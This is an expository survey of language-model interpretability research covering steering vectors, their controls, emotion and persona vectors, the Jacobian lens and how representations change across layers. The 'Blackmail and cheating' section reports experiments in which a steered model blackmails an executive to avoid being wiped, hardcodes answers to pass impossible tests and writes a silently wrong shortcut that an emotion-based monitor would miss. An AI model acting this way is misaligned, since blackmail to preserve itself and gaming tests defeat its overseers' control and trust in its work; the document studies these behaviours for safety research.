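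Strengths from different studies are hard to compare because the total change also depends on how many layers and tokens are modified. Since later layers only add to the residual stream, adding vectors at ten layers in a row can produce nearly ten times the change of adding one. Beaglehole and colleagues add a vector at every layer and token, with a coefficient that differs by concept and model. According to Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens* page, swaps were easy to overdo in smaller models and needed to be applied at fewer layers.

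Which tokens the vector is added to also affects what the experiment tests. Adding it to the whole conversation changes how the model processes the request as well as how it answers. Adding it just to the words that name one option in a choice tests only whether the model treats that option differently.

### Controls

Adding a random direction of the same length as the concept vector shows how much of an effect comes from disturbing the model at all. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) uses five random directions. It also tests 24 concepts in matched pairs, such as Paris and Tokyo, so a vector for Paris has to favour words about Paris over words about Tokyo. A useless vector would score higher than all five random directions one time in six by chance, so the evidence has to come from many concepts together.

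The same audit traced an apparent change in steering with model size to a combination of measurement choices rather than any single one. The initial analysis measured strength in raw units, looked only at the first output token, and always steered at two-thirds of the model's depth. When the researchers used a measure of specificity instead, they found no significant trend, with or without scaling by the activation's length and whether they fixed the settings or chose them on held-out data.

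Reversing the vector's sign is another easy control. If adding a vector raises a behaviour and subtracting it lowers the behaviour, general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation. The output also has to remain usable, which some measures don't test. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), a language model judges whether a concept is present, and any related word counts even if the sentence makes no sense, so a model that repeated one related word forever would pass. The paper says that it doesn't assess quality, which is reasonable for studying how concept presence varies with strength.

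*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) warns that an intervention can raise accuracy and appear to repair a model's reasoning when it only makes the model more likely to output certain labels. Suppose the right answer to 70 of 100 questions is "yes" and the model answers 60 of the 100 correctly. Adding a vector that makes it always answer "yes" raises its score to 70 without improving its reasoning. On a test set with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, the model with this vector added would score only 50%.

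Finally, a vector may carry over content besides the concept from the texts used to compute it. Sofroniew and colleagues computed their emotion vectors from stories, so they checked whether steering made Claude Sonnet 4.5 mention events from those stories. When asked "What just happened?", the steered model still replied that it had no context for the question. The "angry" vector changed the tone of the reply, with the word "THIS" in capitals, but the plots of the stories didn't appear.

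### Emotion vectors and preferences

The preference experiment mentioned earlier is one of the most detailed tests of whether reading and steering agree. For each of the 4,032 ordered pairs of activities, Sofroniew and colleagues counted the higher-scoring of the tokens "A" and "B" as the model's choice. The resulting Elo ratings ranged from 521 for giving instructions for a mass-casualty attack to 2885 for openly admitting uncertainty. Formatting data into tables was rated 1374.

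They then split the activities into two halves and steered only on the words naming the activities in one half, at a strength of 0.5 in the middle layers. Steering with "blissful" raised the Elo ratings of those activities by an average of 212 points. On the standard Elo scale, an activity that had won half its comparisons with an equally rated rival would now win 77% of them. Steering with "hostile" lowered the ratings by 303 points, which would reduce that share to 15%.

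Readings and steering effects matched across 35 vectors (r = 0.85), but these are not 35 independent confirmations. How well an emotion's readings correlated with preference depended largely on how pleasant the emotion is (r = 0.76 with pleasantness ratings by a language model), so most of the 35 results may reflect the effect of pleasantness.

The strength of 0.5 is a bigger concern. Readings on the "blissful" vector ranged from −0.019 to 0.038 across the 64 activities. If these are cosine similarities, like other readings in the study, the added vector was about 13 times as large as the highest natural reading. The model's descriptions of the activities also suggest that 0.5 is too strong. When Sofroniew and colleagues asked what it is like to defraud elderly people of their savings, the model with "blissful" added at 0.3 called this "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, it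 described making someone's day brighter and no longer mentioned fraud. Some of the shift in preference may therefore come from the model losing track of the activity.

A vector can also affect the reply without making the model express the emotion. The researchers computed separate vectors for the speaker's emotion and the other speaker's emotion in a conversation. After a plain greeting, adding the vector for "the other speaker is afraid" made the model offer reassurance, and adding the vector for "the other speaker is angry" made it apologize. The vector for the speaker's own fear made the model ask for help. Some of these replies were badly written, such as "I wish I could felt like I was gone" for sadness, which is a sign that the vector was added too strongly.

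### Blackmail and cheating

The best-known results use much smaller strengths, between −0.1 and 0.1. In one scenario, the model plays Alex, an AI assistant that reads a company's emails. Alex learns that the company will wipe it in seven minutes, that only the chief technology officer can stop this, and that he is having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues used an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognized the test too often to attempt blackmail. These are the rates of blackmail in that scenario:

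| Vector | Subtracted (−0.05) | No steering | Added (+0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Desperate" | 0% | 22% | 72% |
| "Calm" | 66% | 22% | 0% |

The two vectors have opposite effects, and reversing the sign of either one reverses its effect, which is hard to explain by general damage to the model. Adding either "happy" or "sad" lowered the blackmail rate, so the unpleasantness of an emotion doesn't explain the results by itself. Subtracting "nervous" raised the rate, and the model then showed few of the moral reservations it usually voiced even when it blackmailed.

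Anger had a less regular effect. Blackmail peaked at a strength of about 0.025 and became less common beyond that. In the transcripts at 0.1, the model told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. Subtracting "calm" at 0.1 often had the same result. Because the test counted only blackmail, the lower rate could suggest that strong anger makes the model safer, even though its behaviour arguably got worse.

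The programming experiments used seven tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. The model could admit this or cheat, for example by writing the expected answers into the code. With the "desperate" vector, cheating rose from about 5% at a steering strength of −0.1 to about 70% at +0.1. The 5% is the rate with desperation suppressed, not the model's ordinary rate. With the "calm" vector, cheating fell from about 65% to about 10% over the same range.

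One task was to add up a list of numbers faster than is possible in Python. All the test lists happened to have evenly spaced numbers, so a formula could replace the sum. Without steering, the model used this trick in 30% of runs. It did so in every run with "desperate" added at 0.05, and in none with the same amount subtracted. In one steered run, its program checked only the spacing of ten numbers, so it would silently give wrong sums for lists that were unevenly spaced elsewhere. Subtracting "calm" produced outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT.", but the written reasoning in the run with the ten-number check showed no sign of desperation, so a monitor that looked for emotional language would have missed it.

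The effects on flattery show how hard it is to change one trait alone. Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" direction made the model more likely to agree with users when it shouldn't, but subtracting any of them made it harsh. When a user claimed that their paintings predicted the future, the model with "loving" added at a strength of 0.1 encouraged the belief. With "calm" subtracted at the same strength, it swore at the user and told them to see a psychiatrist immediately.

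A vector can be active during a behaviour without having much influence on it. Sofroniew and colleagues also computed "deflection" vectors, for emotions that a character has reason to feel but doesn't show. The anger deflection vector was active while the model drafted its politely worded blackmail email, but steering with the deflection vectors had modest or insignificant effects on the blackmail rate. This makes the results for "desperate" more convincing, because it shows that vectors computed in a similar way don't all have large effects.

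### Character traits

In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) also computed directions for character traits, including evil, sycophancy and a tendency to invent facts. From a short description of a trait, a language model writes instructions that encourage or discourage it. The trait's vector is the difference between the average activations on responses to the two sets of instructions. Adding the vector made the trait more pronounced. Even when nothing was added, changes along the vector tracked shifts in the model's character during further training. Researchers have also found a direction that affects whether a model refuses requests.

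### Comparison with prompting

Steering is not the only way to make a model write about something. A user can simply ask. Wu and colleagues compared the two in AXBENCH, using 500 concepts per layer and two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. A language model rated each response from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept (c), relevance to the instruction (i) and fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

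score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

This formula penalizes a failure on any one count. Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give 1.2, and a rating of 0 on any count makes the whole score 0. For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths on five instructions and tested the best one on another five. These are the averages over the four layers, next to the scores for detecting the same concepts:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
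|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder entry, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder entry, chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Logistic regression | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting was clearly best at steering. The mean difference had the highest detection score, but its lead over logistic regression and ReFT-r1 was not statistically significant. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns one direction for both detection and steering. Its training also makes responses containing the concept more probable when the direction is added. ReFT-r1 came closest to prompting at steering because it was trained on the effect that the steering test measures.

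How well a method detected concepts did not reliably predict how well it steered the model. Logistic regression detected concepts almost as well as the mean difference but scored less than half as high when its direction was added. Using labelled texts to pick the autoencoder entry greatly improved detection but slightly worsened steering. One possible explanation, proposed in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), is that the difference between two activations combines several concepts whose directions overlap, so even a vector that separates the classes well varies in effect from one prompt to the next.

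With every steering method, responses became less relevant to the instruction as the steering strength increased. In the earlier layers, stronger steering eventually made the concept itself less present in the responses. Prompting has an advantage because the model can mention the concept where it fits, while a fixed vector pushes every token equally.

The gap was also wider in the larger model. Prompting scored about 0.71 in the 2-billion-parameter model and 1.07 in the 9-billion one, while steering with the mean difference stayed at 0.24. Both models are small by current standards, so the exact gap may not carry over to larger ones. The comparison is still strong evidence against steering as a general substitute for prompts. It is less relevant to experiments that use steering to learn what a direction does, because a prompt can't isolate a single direction.

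### Steering vectors and autoencoder features

In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla found that vectors that steer toward a concept rarely resemble the autoencoder entry, or feature, for that concept. The study covered 950 concepts from AXBENCH and the security benchmark CryptoBench, with four steering methods at five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT. Shukla broke each vector down into autoencoder features and checked whether the matching one was among the top 20. It was there at most 0.4% of the time, or for about four of the 950 concepts. With a dictionary of 16,000 features, chance alone would give about one, and none of the 20 combinations of method and layer did significantly better than that.

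The problem may be the vectors. Shukla found that when the vectors computed by formula lined up with features, those features mostly concerned formatting and syntax. That would make sense if the vectors came from AXBENCH's own training texts, because two models with different styles wrote those texts.

But the features are not a reliable standard either. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the features' automatic descriptions are biased toward particular tokens and miss more abstract concepts. A concept may also be spread over several features, none of which ranks high. In AXBENCH, steering with the features worked less well than steering with the mean difference, so a vector that matched the features perfectly would not necessarily be better.

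The vectors trained by gradient descent had the largest effects on behaviour, yet they were nearly perpendicular to the features for their concepts. This is possible because very different changes can have the same effect later in the network. Suppose a later layer makes the model write about rivers whenever the sum of two coordinates is high, and ordinary texts about rivers raise only the first coordinate. An autoencoder would learn the first coordinate as the feature for rivers. A vector along the second coordinate would be perpendicular to that feature but would steer the model just as well.

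Shukla's test shows that a steering vector can work without pointing along the labelled feature, but it doesn't show whether the vector or the feature is wrong. Removing the feature would help, because if the vector still works, it doesn't depend on that feature.

### From an effect to an explanation

If steering succeeds and the controls hold, the later layers respond to the direction in a way related to the concept. But the model may not rely on the direction in ordinary use, as the toy model with "tears" illustrated. The blackmail experiment is stronger evidence of ordinary use than most, because subtracting "desperate" eliminated behaviour that the model otherwise showed in 22% of runs. However, subtracting a fixed amount can push the projection onto the direction below anything found in normal text. Setting the projection to its ordinary average would test more directly whether the behaviour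 depended on it.

A failure to steer is just as hard to interpret. *Representation Without Control* (2026) tests a Gemma model for the realization effect, the human tendency to take fewer risks after a settled loss than after a loss on paper. The researchers could read the distinction between the two kinds of loss from the activations, but steering along it didn't control the model's behaviour. They had changed only the last token's activations at layer 18, and they suggest trying other layers, all tokens and several layers at once next. Until someone does, the result could mean either that the model doesn't use the direction or that the researchers steered at the wrong place.

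Even a successful removal may affect only one of the ways a model uses a concept. *J-Space*, an article on the Jacobian lens, describes an intervention that made "Spanish" unavailable for explicit report and flexible reasoning, but the model's automatic language processing still used that information. If the researchers had tested only the automatic processing, they would have concluded that the direction did nothing.

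## What the model represents at different depths

A probe or a steering vector can fail because the researcher chose the wrong layer. In the usual picture, early layers represent mostly individual words, middle layers represent more abstract properties of the text, and the last layers represent the next token. Several kinds of evidence support this order, but they differ on where the transitions occur, and at least one model doesn't follow the pattern.

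### Emotion from layer to layer

Sofroniew and colleagues compared emotion readings at each layer for prompts that differ in only one place. In one pair, a user married for ten years writes that things have been really "hard" or really "good" lately, then describes the same anniversary party in both versions. At the word "hard" or "good", the readings on the "happy" vector differed most in the early layers. On the words about the party, the readings hardly differed in the early layers but still differed in the late ones. The early readings depended on the current word, and the late ones also reflected what came before it.

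In another pair of prompts, a cheerful user reports taking 1,000 or 8,000 mg of Tylenol and says all their pain is gone. As in the painkiller test, only the number indicates the danger. At the digit that differs, the early layers showed no systematic difference between the two prompts. In later layers, the "terrified" reading was higher for the larger dose, with the largest gap at the colon after "Assistant". Since the user is cheerful in both prompts, the higher reading reflects the danger rather than the user's mood.

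The model also takes several layers to process negation. When a user wrote about feeling or not feeling an emotion, the early-layer readings at the emotion word were similarly positive in both cases. By the late layers, the reading for the negated version had dropped to nearly zero. But at the end of the user's statement, even the early-layer readings differed between the two versions, so position in the text matters as well as depth.

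Sofroniew and colleagues also wrote 16 texts in which two people feel different emotions and the text later refers back to each of them. When a word like "her" referred to a calm friend, the "calm" reading at that word was low in early layers and rose in later ones. The word itself has no emotional tone, so the model must have retrieved the emotion from earlier in the text.

About two-thirds of the way through the model, the readings seem to reflect the upcoming text. The researchers took eight prompts in which the user's emotion differs from the one a good reply would express, and had the model write the first 20 tokens of each reply. The average readings on the reply correlated more strongly with readings at the colon after "Assistant" (r = 0.87) than with readings at the end of the user's message (r = 0.59). This is good evidence that these layers contain information about the coming reply,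 but it doesn't show that other layers lack it.

The party and Tylenol results each come from a single prompt, and the study doesn't specify the layer at which "early" becomes "late". The researchers also computed a separate vector at each layer, so the early readings may instead be low because early-layer vectors are good at detecting emotional words but poor at detecting context, even when the layer already represents it.

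The arrangement of the emotion vectors changes much less. The researchers computed the cosine similarities between all the emotion vectors at each of 14 evenly spaced layers and found that the pattern of similarities remained similar from the early-middle layers to the late ones. If fear is close to anxiety and far from joy at one of these layers, it usually is at the others too. The vectors can keep this arrangement while responding to single words at one layer and to the whole situation at another.

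### The Jacobian lens

Emotion vectors detect only the concepts that researchers chose in advance. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, instead turns an activation into a ranked list of words from the model's vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

The logit lens reads an activation as if the remaining layers would leave it unchanged. The J-lens first estimates what the remaining layers usually do to it. To compute the lens for layer l, the researchers run the model on a text and calculate how much a tiny change to each coordinate of the activation h_(l,t), at position t, would change each coordinate of the final activation at position t′. These numbers form a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian. The researchers then average such matrices over positions and over 1,000 texts of 128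 tokens each:

J_l = average over texts, t and t′ ≥ t of ∂h_(final,t′) / ∂h_(l,t)

To read a new activation, they multiply it by this matrix, rescale the result as the model normally would, and apply the unembedding matrix W_U:

lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U norm(J_l h_l))

If J_l is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, this is the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues mostly used a version in which "final" means the second-to-last layer, because including the last block sometimes added noise.

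Suppose that activations have two coordinates, that the unembedding row for "web" is (1, 0), and that the row for "spider" is (0, 1). An activation of (3, 0) then gets a logit-lens score of 3 for "web" and 0 for "spider". If later layers, on average, multiply the first coordinate by 0.2 and add 0.9 times its original value to the second, the expected final activation is (0.6, 2.7), so the J-lens gives "spider" the higher score. The J-lens vector for "spider" at this layer is (0.9, 1), the direction in which a small change most increases the word's expected score.

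Averaging over many texts separates a model's general tendency to say a word from how one text uses it. Including later positions matters because a model often retrieves information before it needs it. Neel Nanda's *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* gives the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At "Jordan", the model already retrieves the fact that he plays basketball and may use it later, even though "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word. According to Nanda, versions of the lens restricted to the current position scored only slightly better than the logit lens, so most of the measured advantage over the logit lens comes from the later positions.

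Different lenses can show different content in the same layer. For one question, the model had to identify the planet Mars to give the answer "red". The J-lens ranked "color" first in the earlier middle layers, then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also found "Mars" and "red", but gave meaningless fragments in the earlier layers. The tuned lens, which is trained to match the model's final prediction, ranked "red" first from a depth of 0.38 onward. Both results can be right, because the tuned lens shows what can be predicted from a layer, while the J-lens estimates what the activation itself tends to make the model output. The J-lens is therefore better suited to finding intermediate steps. Consistent with this, removing its directions changed the model's answers on multi-step questions about twice as much as removing the directions from either of the other lenses.

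The J-lens may not work in every model. *J-Lens: a failed replication on GPT-2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that it did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. Using 150 texts instead of 30 made almost no difference. This is partly expected, since Gurnee and colleagues also found the J-lens worse than the logit lens at predicting Claude's next token in most layers. But the J-lens also did worse on a test that was supposed to favour it. Nanda reproduced the main results on Qwen 3.6 27B, a much larger and more recent model than GPT-2, so the method may depend on abilities that small models lack.

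### The band between a third and nine-tenths

Gurnee and colleagues number layers from 0 to 100, so L38 means 38% of the way through the model and not the 38th layer. The layers they sampled are about four points apart, so the borders can't be more precise than that. Four measures mark out the middle band, from L38 to L92:

| Measure | Before L38 | L38 to L92 | After L92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the top lens words include the model's predicted next token | Almost never | Rises slowly | Jumps steeply |
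| How far a few words stand out from the rest (excess kurtosis) | Almost not at all | Strongly | Less again |
| How often the top word stays the same at nearby positions | About as often as by chance | Much more often | Close to chance again |
| Share of the activation's dimensions that the lens vectors span | Small | Most of them | Slightly larger |

The third measure is the most informative about abstraction because a topic or a judgment about the text can stay the same over many tokens. If the lens only picked up the current word or the next one, its top word would change at almost every position.

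The researchers also found an early, a middle and a late block of layers when they compared how the lens vectors are arranged at each layer. However, they chose the middle band's upper border after looking at the results, and they have no principled definition that separates an abstract representation from preparation for the next token. Nanda accepts that models store intermediate results in this way but is not convinced of all the details about the band, some of which may not hold in other models.

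Within the band, what the model represents changes as it completes each step of a calculation. Given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Claude Opus 4.5 has to compute 21, then 42, then 49. None of these numbers appeared in the lens in the first third of the model. The number 21 reached the top of the lens's list first, at around L71, followed by 42 about eight points later and 49 only in the final layers. Copying activations between runs confirmed this order without relying on the lens. A probe for 42 at a depth of 0.7 could therefore fail because the model hasn't computed 42 yet.

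The same direction can also have different effects at different depths. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 sentences that imply something without naming it. One sentence described a trip with croissants and the Louvre, and they asked the model to name either the country described or a different country. Removing the lens vector for "France" between L75 and L92 made the model less likely to say "France" in both tasks. Removing it between L38 and L54 hardly affected the first task, but in the second it made the model name the country it was supposed to avoid about five times as often. Across 63 such items, the model seems to use the concept in the earlier layers to rule out an answer and in the later layers to produce one.

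What a layer represents also depends on how the model was trained. In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers used a prompt like the Tylenol one and read the lens at L58 on the word "is" in "all my pain is gone". In the finished version of Claude, the top words included "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" when the dose was 8,000 mg, and "safe" when it was 1,000 mg. In the base model, which had only learned to predict text, the top words were "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses. The warnings appeared in the base model only once it began writing its reply.

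### How much of the band is abstract

To estimate how many lens vectors are active at once, Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt each activation as a sum of K lens vectors with positive weights. They increased K until adding another lens vector helped no more than adding a random direction. The count was almost zero in the first third of the model and about 25 in the band, though it varied between texts.

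Even in the band, those 25 vectors never explained more than 10% of the variance in activations beyond what random directions explained. Many of the sparse autoencoder features that don't align with the lens vectors seem to record details of form, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation. The lens has vectors only for words that are single tokens, so it detects "blackmail" only as the fragment "black". Abstract concepts without a single-token name could account for more of the variance, so 10% is not an upper limit on abstract content.

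The 25 vectors represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. After the model had read only "shark" in a list, the lens already showed "whale", "fish" and "ocean". When the words in the list were unrelated, about six of the words read so far were present somewhere in the band at any time, but only one or two were present at any single layer. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues also suggest, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, that the method inflates the count because several vectors can describe one object or scene.

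To test what this small part of the activation does, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens vectors at every token over a range of layers. They kept the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the removal wouldn't just stop the model from giving its answer. Over the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Scores on sentiment classification, grammatical acceptability and multiple-choice questions barely changed.

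This suggests that multi-step reasoning depends on the lens vectors much more than simple classification does. But the tasks also differ in the kind of answer they require. In all five tasks that were essentially unaffected, the model picks an answer from a few options or copies it from a passage. In the seven most affected, which include translation, summarizing and trivia questions as well as two-step reasoning, it has to produce the words itself. Since the lens finds directions that lead to particular words, removing them could interfere with producing words even when little reasoning is involved. The experiment protects only the ten most likely next tokens, not words the model would use later.

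Swapping lens vectors gives more direct evidence for the role in reasoning. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", replacing the vector for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6, although neither animal is named in the prompt. In Sonnet 4.5, such swaps gave the intended answer on 70% of 50 questions. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 points earlier in the model than swapping the answer, so the "spider" vector wasn't just encoding the answer "8". In Qwen, Nanda found some questions on which the two swaps worked about equally well, so the order may be less clear in that model.

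Results on mathematics problems fit the same explanation. The damage was much smaller when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it had to answer directly, presumably because it could read the intermediate results from its written reasoning.

### Is there abstract content before the band?

The lens shows very little in the first third of the model, but this could be a limitation of the lens. It reads an activation through its average effect on the output, and early layers are far from the output. If early layers represent a concept in a form that later layers use differently depending on the context, those effects could cancel out when averaged. The four measures in the table can't rule this out because they all depend on the lens.

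Gurnee and colleagues therefore ran an experiment whose main measurement doesn't use it. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they filled the gap with a mixture of the input vectors for two countries, A and B:

e = (1 − α) e_B + α e_A

They increased α from 0 to 1 and measured how far the activation at each layer had moved from its value for B toward its value for A:

share = (h_α − h_B) · (h_A − h_B) / ‖h_A − h_B‖²

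The share is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A. In the early layers, it rose roughly in proportion to α. From about L38 onward, it stayed near 0 or 1 and switched abruptly between them at some value of α, as if the model represented only one country at a time. Even when the mixture was most ambiguous on average, most individual sentences ended up close to one country or the other.

This makes it unlikely that the border near L38 is purely a product of the lens. However, the change is gradual. If the share were proportional to α, moving it from 10% to 90% would require increasing α by 0.8. The required increase fell steeply between about L21 and L42, so much of the sharpening happened before the band began. The experiment also concerns only which word is in the input, and a model could identify the word at one depth and represent sentiment or truth at another.

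The truth directions described earlier were clearest in LLaMA3-8B at a depth of 0.38, which is some independent evidence that certain abstract content is easy to read well before the late middle layers. That depth also matches the start of the band, though this could be a coincidence because the models are different.

### Intrinsic dimension and stages of inference

A different approach measures the shape of the activations without looking for any concept. Activations with thousands of coordinates may lie close to a curved surface with far fewer dimensions, just as a coiled wire is one-dimensional although each of its points has three coordinates. The number of dimensions of that surface, d, is called the intrinsic dimension. One way to estimate it is to count how many other activations lie within a short distance of a given one, and see how the count grows as the distance increases. Doubling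 the distance roughly doubles the count if d is 1, quadruples it if d is 2, and multiplies it by 2^d in general.

*Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) found that the intrinsic dimension of activations peaks in the intermediate layers of several language models. The peak was much smaller for random text and absent in untrained models, so it reflects something the models learned about language. Activations also became useful for tests of grammar and meaning at roughly this point. Activations at one model's peak could predict those at another's, but not the initial representation of the input or the activations in later layers. We would expect this if the models build similar abstract representations in their middle layers and later convert them into something else.

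Layers after the peak appear to focus on prediction. *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (2024) compares activations with scans of people's brain activity. The higher a layer's intrinsic dimension, the better its activations predicted the scans (ρ = 0.85). Layers before the peak differed from those after it, which the paper describes as turning to next-token prediction. The change was sharp in most of the models but more gradual in the Pythia family.

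Researchers can also disturb the layers and observe what breaks. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted layers and swapped neighbouring ones in eight models, which kept 72 to 95% of their original prediction accuracy without retraining. They propose four stages:

1. The first layers combine tokens with their immediate context.
2. The following layers build up features of the task and of the people and things in the text.
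3. The second half begins with a shift toward the vocabulary, as the model assembles candidate predictions.
4. The last layer removes features that would add noise to the prediction.

The order resembles the one from the J-lens, but the turn toward the output comes at a depth of about 0.5 instead of 0.92. One explanation is that the two studies measure different things. An activation can resemble the vectors for words without resembling the vector for the next word, as with "spider" in the question about legs, which the model won't say. In Claude, the lens words also matched the next token gradually more often throughout the band, before the jump at the end. Abstract content and preparation for the output probably overlap for much of the second half of the model. Models also tolerate swapped neighbouring layers, which is another reason to doubt that the stages have sharp borders.

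Skean and colleagues reported in 2025 that activations from intermediate layers often work better than those from the last layer as inputs for other language tasks. This is consistent with the last layer being specialized for predicting the next token, but it doesn't show which layer is best for steering.

### A model in which pleasantness fades early

Van der Ben and colleagues, whose small-scale replication of the emotion study appeared in June 2026, computed emotion vectors at nearly every layer of Gemma-4-E4B and Apertus-8B. At each layer they found the direction along which the emotion vectors vary most and correlated positions along it with human ratings of pleasantness. With the stories written by Gemma, the correlations were:

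| Approximate depth | Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| 0.38 | 0.83 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.57 |
| 0.95 | 0.18 | 0.76 |

Apertus roughly follows the pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the correlation was 0.81 about two-thirds of the way through. In Gemma, by contrast, the correlation fell from 0.83 at layer 16 to 0.14 at layer 17 and never recovered. With the stories written by Apertus, it fell just as abruptly, from 0.75 to 0.13. If the researchers had tested only the layer two-thirds of the way through, they would have concluded that Gemma's emotion vectors are not organized by pleasantness.

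Van der Ben and colleagues also compared the overall arrangement of the emotion vectors across layers using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which equals 1 when two arrangements are the same apart from rotation and overall size. For Gemma, CKA was at least 0.73 between any two layers, including layers on opposite sides of the drop, so the drop doesn't mean that the later layers stop representing pleasantness.

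A small change in the arrangement of emotion vectors can have a large effect on their main axis. Suppose the vectors differ only in pleasantness and formality, which are uncorrelated. At one layer, pleasantness has a variance of 4 and formality a variance of 3, so pleasantness is the main axis, and the correlation between the main axis and pleasantness is 1. At the next layer, the variances are 3 and 4, so formality is the main axis and the correlation falls to 0, although both properties are still easy to read. The CKA between the two layers is (4·3 + 3·4) / (4² + 3²) = 0.96. Something like this may have happened in Gemma. Training probes on pleasantness ratings at each layer would test it.

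The results from the early layers of Apertus also call for caution. The correlation stayed almost exactly the same between layers 2 and 8, which would be surprising if the layers were gradually building up a representation of emotion. A few very large coordinates may dominate the main axis there and hide everything else. Van der Ben and colleagues averaged over all the tokens in each story, including the first, where models often have unusually large activations, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues started at the 50th token.

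Even where pleasantness remained easy to read, its direction changed with depth. In Apertus, when the model's own stories were used, the pleasantness directions at different layers never had a cosine above 0.49 with each other, even in the later layers where the correlations were high. A vector computed at one layer may therefore not work at another, even if both layers arrange concepts similarly.

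## Why the best direction and layer for reading differ from the best for steering

In experiments, the best direction and layer for reading a concept usually differ from the best for steering, by an amount that depends on the concept and on how researchers measure the effect. Simple examples show that the two directions can differ even in an ideal model. Researchers who want to steer a model still often train a probe at every layer, pick the most accurate one, and add its direction to the activations at that layer. In doing so, they assume that the same direction and layer are best for both reading and steering.

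### Word differences and context differences

Park and colleagues treat a concept as something that can change while everything else about a word stays the same, such as its gender or its language. They give two definitions of what it means for a model to represent a concept linearly. One uses the rows of the unembedding matrix. If w_queen − w_king, w_woman − w_man and all similar differences point the same way, that shared direction g represents gender. It automatically works as a probe, because the softmax formula gives

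log [P(queen) / P(king)] = (w_queen − w_king) · h_L = α g · h_L

where α is a positive number that can vary from one pair of words to the next. Unlike a trained probe, g doesn't pick up correlations in the training texts. If French texts were mostly about men, a trained probe could learn to treat French as evidence of maleness, but g would not.

The other definition compares contexts. "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England," lead to different probabilities for the gender of the next word but, ideally, the same probabilities for its language. If the final vectors of all such pairs differ along one direction s, then s represents gender. Park and colleagues prove that adding s to the final vector makes "queen" more likely relative to "king" and doesn't change how likely "king" is relative to "roi", French for "king".

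A vocabulary of four words is enough to show why g and s can differ:

| Word | Vector | Score change from adding (1, 0) | Score change from adding (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| queen | (1, 0) | +1 | +1 |
| roi | (1, 1) | +1 | 0 |
| reine | (2, 1) | +2 | +1 |

The gender difference is (1, 0) in both languages, so g = (1, 0). But adding g also raises the scores of the French words, because g isn't perpendicular to the language difference, (1, 1). The vector (1, −1) is, so adding it changes only gender. This vector is 45 degrees from g, the direction for reading gender.

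Training doesn't determine this angle. If we multiply all the word vectors by an invertible matrix A and all the final vectors by the transpose of its inverse, every score stays the same, but most angles change. According to *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, the versions of the hypothesis differ in which such representations they treat as the same. Park and colleagues therefore replace the dot product with a causal inner product, under which concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular:

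⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ C⁻¹ b

Here C is the covariance matrix of the word vectors over the whole vocabulary. The formula relies on the assumption that we can infer little about the gender of a randomly chosen dictionary word from its language. Even under this assumption, the theory leaves one free number per dimension, and Park and colleagues set all of them to 1.

The same matrix converts reading directions into steering directions, because C⁻¹g points along s. In the four-word example, C has 0.5 and 0.25 on its diagonal and 0.25 elsewhere, so C⁻¹g = (4, −4), a multiple of (1, −1). *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the causal inner product as a change of coordinates after which the ordinary dot product works. In the example, we can subtract the second coordinate from the first in every word vector and add the first to the second in every final vector.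 This leaves all the scores unchanged, and both g and s become (1, 0).

Park and colleagues tested these ideas on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. For 26 of 27 concepts, the differences between paired words lined up much better than those between random words. A French–Spanish direction computed only from word pairs separated passages of French and Spanish Wikipedia, while the gender direction did not. After "Long live the", adding more of the gender steering vector made "queen" the most likely next word and eventually pushed "king" out of the top five. But the theory covers only the final vector and doesn't provide an equivalent matrix for the middle layers.

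### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they predict behaviour from brain recordings. In 2014, Stefan Haufe and colleagues distinguished filters from patterns. A filter is the set of weights that best extracts a signal from the measurements, and a pattern is how that signal appears in them. A filter can give weight to a measurement that is useful only for cancelling noise, as in the earlier example with correlated coordinates.

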